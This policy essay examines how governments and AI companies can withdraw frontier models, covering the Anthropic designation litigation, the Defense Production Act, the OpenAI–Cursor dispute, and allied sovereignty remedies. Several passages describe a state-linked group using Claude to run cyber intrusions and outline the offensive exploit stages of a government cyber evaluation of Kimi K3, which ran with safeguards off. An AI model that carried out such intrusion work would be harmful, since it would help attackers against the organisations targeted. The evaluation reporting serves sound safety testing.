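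Lin had considered what appear to be the same two incidents and saw little significance in them. The researchers were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, for the D.C. Circuit majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. The majority did not need to find that the company could tamper with an installed model. It also concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malice.

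Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and related action by other agencies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims.

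On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and by 20 November the court had not decided. Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

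### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Neither court had to decide whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, because Hegseth excluded the company instead.

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it before other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In January 2001 officials used the Act, together with a natural gas law, to make suppliers keep selling gas to a California utility when the suppliers feared it could not pay. A similar order could probably make Anthropic keep supplying a version of Claude that it already sells to the Pentagon.

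It is less clear that the Act could remove Anthropic's two bans. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that the bans were such terms, since its policy for the Pentagon had always contained them. Officials could reply that the phrase covers matters such as price and delivery, and that the rules let the department order a supplier to accept anyway. Section 101 also lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, which would help the government's case.

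An order to change the model would be the hardest to defend. Removing the bans would need no engineering, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But Claude might refuse a task because of its training, and if officials wanted a more obedient model, Anthropic would have to train one. The Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. President Biden's use of the Act in 2023 is a weak precedent for such an order, because it made AI developers report on their most powerful models rather than train new ones.

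### Can a supplier that refuses some uses be reliable?

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the case against Anthropic for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of AI that the military depends on. The best evidence for this comes from Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, who said the company expected the department to call it in real time for permission if it needed an exception to one of the bans. No commander could accept having to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a battle.

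But the department would have needed an exception only for the two banned uses, which it knew about before it signed. A buyer can plan around a known limit, for instance by using another company's model for autonomous weapons. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company that agreed to a use and then stopped halfway through an operation would be unreliable, but the California record contains no example of Anthropic doing so. Reliability is therefore a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to compel or punish Anthropic.

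In *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026), Varona reports Anthropic's reply that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Amodei's point about surveillance shows that such refusals can matter, because a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does. Where the law is out of date, a supplier's refusal may be the only obstacle to surveillance.

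Anthropic's refusal was not much of an obstacle for the Pentagon, since OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Hegseth had a fair point that voters did not choose technology executives to make military decisions. Congress could ban the uses Amodei objects to, and that would bind every supplier. Until it does, the state loses little by letting a company refuse, as long as a competitor will do the work. The argument for compulsion would be much stronger if only one company had a model that could meet an urgent need.

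Free-speech law would give a company some protection from compulsion, but nobody knows how much. Lin's ruling was about retaliation. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that a company claiming retaliation must show that its protected expression was a substantial or motivating factor in the harm it suffered. A company that had never criticised the government would instead have to argue that forcing it to supply a model is forcing it to speak. That argument is weak against an order to deliver an existing model but stronger against an order to retrain one, because training shapes what the model will write. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case before the court ruled on the argument.

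Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile. Lin pointed out that using the Defense Production Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger. Hegseth banned the company but told it to keep serving the department for up to six months. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Agencies later discussed using Mythos.

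A supplier can be a risk because it is indispensable, as when a country has only one source of gas. The sensible response is to keep buying while finding a second source. A six-month transition would fit that approach but not a fear of sabotage, since an army that suspected sabotage would hardly keep using the software during active operations. The contradiction is therefore very damaging under section 3252, which is about adversaries, and less so under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA.

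### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular program for writing code, offers models from several developers. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, violated them.

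OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. Cursor would keep the existing models until the deadline but get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, adds that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models after the deadline by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paying standard prices.

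The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the tool will get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the deal strengthens protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies did not publish those protections or the price. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, but nothing confirms it.

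The notice period gave the companies time to settle a dispute that might otherwise have interrupted thousands of developers' work. A strict duty to serve could have been worse, because OpenAI would have had to keep supplying a company it did not trust with a model it considered dangerous, and would have had less leverage to obtain stronger protections. But Cursor's users had good alternatives. A hospital in the same position might have had no alternative and no part in the negotiations.

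### Five remedies

Each of the usual remedies covers some withdrawals and leaves others.

| Remedy | State withdraws from public | Company withdraws from state | Company withdraws from customer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Only if a statute binds officials | Yes, for a planned ending | Yes, for a planned ending | Processors, and longer access for a customer who may misuse the model |
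| Access to an older model | If the order spares it | If the company still serves the state | If the company still serves the customer | Processors and safety repairs for a little-used model |
| Escrow of weights | No | If the contract allows the intended use | Yes, mainly after a bankruptcy | Another copy to guard, and computers ready to run it |
| Several suppliers | Unless the order covers them all | If another supplier accepts the use | Yes | Testing and maintaining two systems |
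| Model on government computers | No | For the installed version only | No | Hardware, staff and security |

Notice is useful only if it gives customers enough time to replace the model. If a water company needs 90 days to test and install a replacement, OpenAI's 76 days' notice would leave it without a model for two weeks. Regulators could set a minimum notice period for essential services, with an exception for customers who are misusing the model.

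Customers can use an older model if the newest one becomes unavailable. Anthropic's customers still had Opus 4.8 in June, and Cursor's would have kept their existing models until November. Customers who have already tested the older model can return to it quickly. But it will be weaker, and the supplier has to keep repairing its safeguards as people find new jailbreaks.

Escrow is common for ordinary software. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who hands it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Model weights would be harder to use than source code, because the customer would need suitable processors and people who could run the model, and the deposit would have to include the model's safety classifiers. An escrow agent in the United States would also have to obey government orders, including any order against sending the weights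 abroad.

Using several suppliers covers the most cases. After the June order, Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. The benefit depends on whether the suppliers fail separately. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of two models is unavailable one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both will be down together about one day in 10,000. If half of each model's downtime comes from government orders that stop both, they will be down together about one day in 200, fifty times as often. A second American supplier is therefore good protection against a commercial dispute but not against a US government order that covers both suppliers.

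A government can protect itself from a supplier by running the model on its own computers. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with the weights no longer depends on the supplier's policy or finances. This is mostly right for open-weight models, although they are a few months behind the best closed ones. The argument only partly applies to a closed model such as the Pentagon's version of Claude. Anthropic couldn't switch off the installed version, but it could decline to provide the next one, and its contract still banned two uses. Because Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, in practice it had to trust the Pentagon to follow those bans.

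## States that depend on models another state can withdraw

A customer can sign up a second supplier in case the first ends its contract. Foreign customers of American AI companies also face the risk that the US government will forbid a willing supplier to serve them. In June 2026 this happened to Anthropic's customers in every allied country on the same evening.

### What allied politicians said and what governments did

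*Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who called AI "a critical infrastructure, as essential as electricity or the Internet". Philippe added that others who control the infrastructure's models and computing power can unplug it. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, said Europe could not remain an open market for technologies that others design, fund and control. Bruno Retailleau and Jordan Bardella, both politicians on the French right, wanted more support for French companies such as the AI developer Mistral.

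The MP Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had emphasised safety over opportunity. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

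The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders asked for his access to Fable 5 to be restored and called for faster work on Dutch models. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned of "digital colonization". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canadians would be if they failed to diversify.

Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in all four countries called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure". But of the politicians that Tom's Hardware and Rennolds quote, only Philippe used the phrase. Most of the others talked about sovereignty and power, which suggests they saw frontier AI as a strategic asset. Carns came closest to claiming dependence, but a hospital can do without a pilot of a model that has been public for three days. Most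 of these politicians were also out of government, so they could warn about losing access without having to fund a remedy.

Governments did less than the statements might suggest. France cited the Anthropic case when it announced that it would replace software from Palantir, an American data company, with a French product. That reduces its dependence on the United States for data software, but not for frontier models. Carney and the Dutch politicians announced no budget or law in the statements quoted.

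The European Commission had published its main plan on 3 June, nine days before the order. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Much of Britain's money also came before the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) lists £2 billion to expand public computing and a £500 million fund for British AI firms, which the government launched in April.

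After the order, the Commission asked for more American AI. It sought access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and a European delegation went to the United States to discuss a technology dialogue, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprinted Axios report. In late June, the EU and several European governments also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. This was a reasonable response for governments without an equivalent model at home, but Washington could still withdraw access.

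### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how a state can use its central position in a global network to gain power over others, which they called "weaponized interdependence". A state that controls a hub can deny others access to the network (the chokepoint effect) or watch the traffic passing through the hub (the panopticon effect).

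Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under European sanctions and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. A state can use a hub in this way only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and its domestic laws and institutions allow officials to act.

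Hosted AI easily meets the first condition. The leading developers are American companies, and because the order bound Anthropic, customers who used Fable 5 through other firms' cloud platforms lost it at the same moment as direct customers. The panopticon effect could also apply. A foreign ministry's prompts pass through its supplier's computers, so a government with legal power over the supplier might obtain them. The second condition is less certain, since no court has decided whether export law covers the use of a hosted model. This uncertainty had no practical effect in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours.

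The theory fits hosted AI less well in another respect. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival network with few members is nearly useless. A Danish ministry doesn't need to use the same model as a French one, so it can switch on its own and lose only the difference in quality. This makes hosted AI a weaker hub than SWIFT for most work.

Coercion also normally comes with a demand, and in June American officials asked allied governments for nothing. Americans lost access too, though only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users. The French MP Philippe Latombe saw the order as proof of an American kill switch, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported his view in an article whose title rejects that reading. The order is better evidence that Washington can deny access than that it was trying to coerce its allies.

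A later government in the supplying state could still attach a demand to access to its models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's argument

In a paper published in August 2026, before peer review, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, that a foreign government can now revoke it, and that attackers will have similar tools regardless. A country could therefore lose its best defensive models while attackers still had comparable ones.

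Woodward and Rogoyski's main example of an attack is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. They acknowledge that this evidence comes from one company describing the misuse of its own product. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its output.

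As an example of AI helping defence, the paper cites Google's Big Sleep agent. In July 2025 it found a critical flaw, already known to attackers, in the SQLite database engine in time for it to be repaired. This shows that AI can help defenders, but not that a country without the best model would be defenceless. The paper calls the danger "prospective rather than immediate" because basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions.

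Few countries appear able to build their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and their developers built all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about five megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

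The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If both trends held, and a frontier run cost $100 million today, a frontier run next year would cost about $350 million, while matching today's model would cost about $35 million. A country could then afford to follow about a year behind the frontier but would find it very hard to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski note that growth in frontier computing may be slowing, which would make following easier.

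Spending more on data centres doesn't necessarily bring independence. An index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, shows that about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. A government might stop renting an American cloud and still need American chips to run its own.

### Which layer protects against which cut-off

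Instead of trying to match the United States, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection. The table tests each against three possible cut-offs.

| Layer | Washington withdraws hosted models | Beijing withholds new weights | Washington stops chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee | Yes, if Washington keeps it | No | Only if it covers chips |
| Local running of models | Yes, if the weights are already there | Existing copies keep working | Existing machines keep working |
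| Open-weight models | Yes, for work they do well enough | Existing copies only | Only on machines already available |
| Pooled regional capacity | Yes, for models the group holds | Partly, if the group can train its own | Existing machines only |
| Talent | Speeds up switching | Helps adapt old models | Helps get more from old chips |
| Basic security | Limits harm from attacks | Limits harm from attacks | Limits harm from attacks |

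Only an access guarantee could keep an ally supplied with the best American models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, data centre investments and credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own models because the United States can shut off American ones at any time. The two proposals protect against different failures, so a government could reasonably pursue both.

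If Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a data centre in Frankfurt, an American order could still make it stop serving Germans. To avoid that risk, a German agency would have to hold a copy of a model's weights and operate the machines itself. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough domestic computing for sensitive government and infrastructure work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They recommend storing the weights in advance and regularly testing the switch to the stored model.

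A country may not want to pay for that alone. Euronews (2026) suggests that Europe could pool computing power with Britain, Canada and Japan as insurance. Pooling makes large machines affordable, but the members would depend on one another. They would need to agree beforehand whose hospitals come first if demand exceeds capacity, and they would still import most of their chips.

Skilled staff shorten the outage when a model is withdrawn. A health service whose staff can test an unfamiliar model might switch in days, while one without them might wait for consultants whom every other customer is also trying to hire. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that testing capacity and a supply of trained people would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

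Basic security limits what attackers can do when they have better models than defenders, but it doesn't restore access or help a firm that has lost productivity. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on securing critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model, and that advice is sound even if nobody cuts off a model again.

### Kimi K3 as a fallback

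The open-weight layer works only if an open-weight model is good enough. The best public test of this for cyber work is the July assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies.

ExploitBench, the main benchmark they used, gives a model a known vulnerability in Chrome's V8 engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The early stages include reproducing a crash. In later stages, the model must read and write memory it shouldn't reach, then take control of the program, and finally run code of the attacker's choice. Across 41 vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage and scored 32.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The older open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2.

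On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 got about halfway on average, while GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

The testers ran only a few evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks. A hospital's security team would therefore get less help from the public Fable 5 than the scores suggest, and could lose less by switching to Kimi K3 than the gap in the scores. The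 scores are a better guide for an agency approved to use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

The tests also measured attack rather than defence. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, but ExploitBench supplies the flaw at the start, so Kimi K3 might be better or worse at defensive work than at writing exploits. The assessment does show that it would be a poor replacement model for a team that has to prove a browser flaw is exploitable before anyone will repair it.

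Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, TechInformed confirms, so a government can keep a copy. It would also need hardware to run the model, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. These would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, based on the price per processor implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster. A ministry could afford that, but an entire health service would need many more processors.

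Later versions of a model may be less useful for cyber defence. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities. This could help prevent attacks, but defenders use some of the same skills to find and test flaws. A government that relies on open weights for security work should keep the older version when it downloads the newer one.

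### China's limits on its own exports

China is also considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, both closed and open-weight. In July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had discussed the limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Chinese officials feared that the United States might use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

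On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft would cover the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that these include models trained on "important data" if they have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and Washington gave much the same reason for restricting Mythos.

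The public had until 15 November to comment, but one requirement took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until the list is final, Chinese exporters must register any export of the listed technologies beforehand. Of the 40 additions, 14 would be prohibited and 26 would need a licence.

The draft does not end open release. It does not cover open-source technology that is already public, and it provides for automatic licences for some exports involving open-source AI. Eight days after the draft appeared, Moonshot still planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro. But officials could later tighten the procedure for granting these licences.

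In June the United States restricted the use of hosted models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that China's draft would instead control the transfer of weights, leaving access through websites and programming interfaces alone. If Beijing applied the draft strictly, a foreign hospital could still send its prompts to a Chinese company, but it might not get the next model to run for itself, which would protect it if another state interrupted the service.

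Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July that American officials were considering limits on the use of Chinese models too. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies signed a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. An ally that runs Chinese models on rented American cloud computers could therefore lose them through a decision in Washington or Beijing. Storing the weights on its own machines is safer, though the models will fall behind newer ones.

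### The supplier's side

The United States has a serious reason to keep the power to withdraw a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws, because a hostile intelligence service could gain access to it through any foreign account. David Sacks reminded critics that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as dangerous and asked for it to be regulated, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026). An American official could fairly object to a promise of access that stayed in force after an ally had let the model leak.

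Control also gives Washington leverage, because allies that want the best models have a reason to accept American terms on chips, minerals or China. President Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe had to be very careful.

But using that leverage encourages customers to leave. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software company Corridor, told The Verge that American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab warned that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but push allies away over time. Developers increasingly rely on foreign revenue, so losing foreign customers would also leave them less money to develop their next models.

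Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Even after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. This supports their point that allies will pay to avoid a cut-off that may never come, but it also suggests that fewer of them will manage to do so with AI. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a frontier model falls behind within months, so a country that built its own would have to keep replacing it. American leverage is therefore likely to last longer for the best models than it did for navigation, even if allies stop using American models for everyday work.

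### What a credible guarantee would contain

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation before a cut-off, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks its word. The June order suggests more specific terms:

- The ally would give the developer a list of verified users, such as its cyber agency and the security teams of hospitals and utilities. Anthropic cut off everyone in June partly because it had no reliable way to check who its users were.
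- The guarantee would set a minimum capability, for instance a model no more than three months behind the best American one. Otherwise the supplier could keep its promise with an obsolete model.
- American officials would have to give reasons and consult the ally before restricting a listed user. In an emergency they could act first, but the restriction would lapse after a few days unless they produced evidence.
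- The ally would hold a tested fallback, ideally a copy of a slightly older model on its own secure machines. It would have to protect that copy to American standards, and it would lose the right to it after a serious leak.

The legal form of a promise by Washington not to block sales matters as much as its terms. An exemption in the export regulations would be quick to create but weak, because 15 C.F.R. 740.2 lets the Commerce Department revoke such exemptions without notice. A statute or treaty would be harder for a president to set aside, though the dispute over Tarapur's nuclear fuel shows that Congress can change the conditions later. The ally would also need a contract with Anthropic, because Washington's promise wouldn't oblige the company to sell.

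In a crisis, the United States would keep the guarantee if it expected to lose more in penalties, sales and future cooperation than it would gain by cutting the ally off. An ally can try to increase those losses. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada proposes a coalition of countries that each control part of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands with ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea with memory chips. She also suggests inviting American firms to build data centres in Europe in return for access agreements. These countries have bargaining power, but withholding machines from American customers would take months to have much effect, while ASML would lose sales immediately. The threat is therefore more useful while the guarantee is being negotiated than immediately after a cut-off.

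An ally can also reduce what Washington would gain from a cut-off. If its listed users are few, verified and closely monitored, disconnecting them does little to keep a dangerous model from China. Lutnick exempted vetted American organisations after two weeks in June, and a similar list of allied agencies would have made it easy for him to exempt them too. An ally can give Washington another reason to keep it connected by sharing the flaws it finds, because many flaws in European networks are also in American ones.

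None of this would help much if a US president wanted a concession on trade or territory, because cutting off the ally's most important users would apply the most pressure, however carefully the ally had vetted them. The ally would then have to rely on the models it could run itself and on whatever it could withhold from the United States in return.
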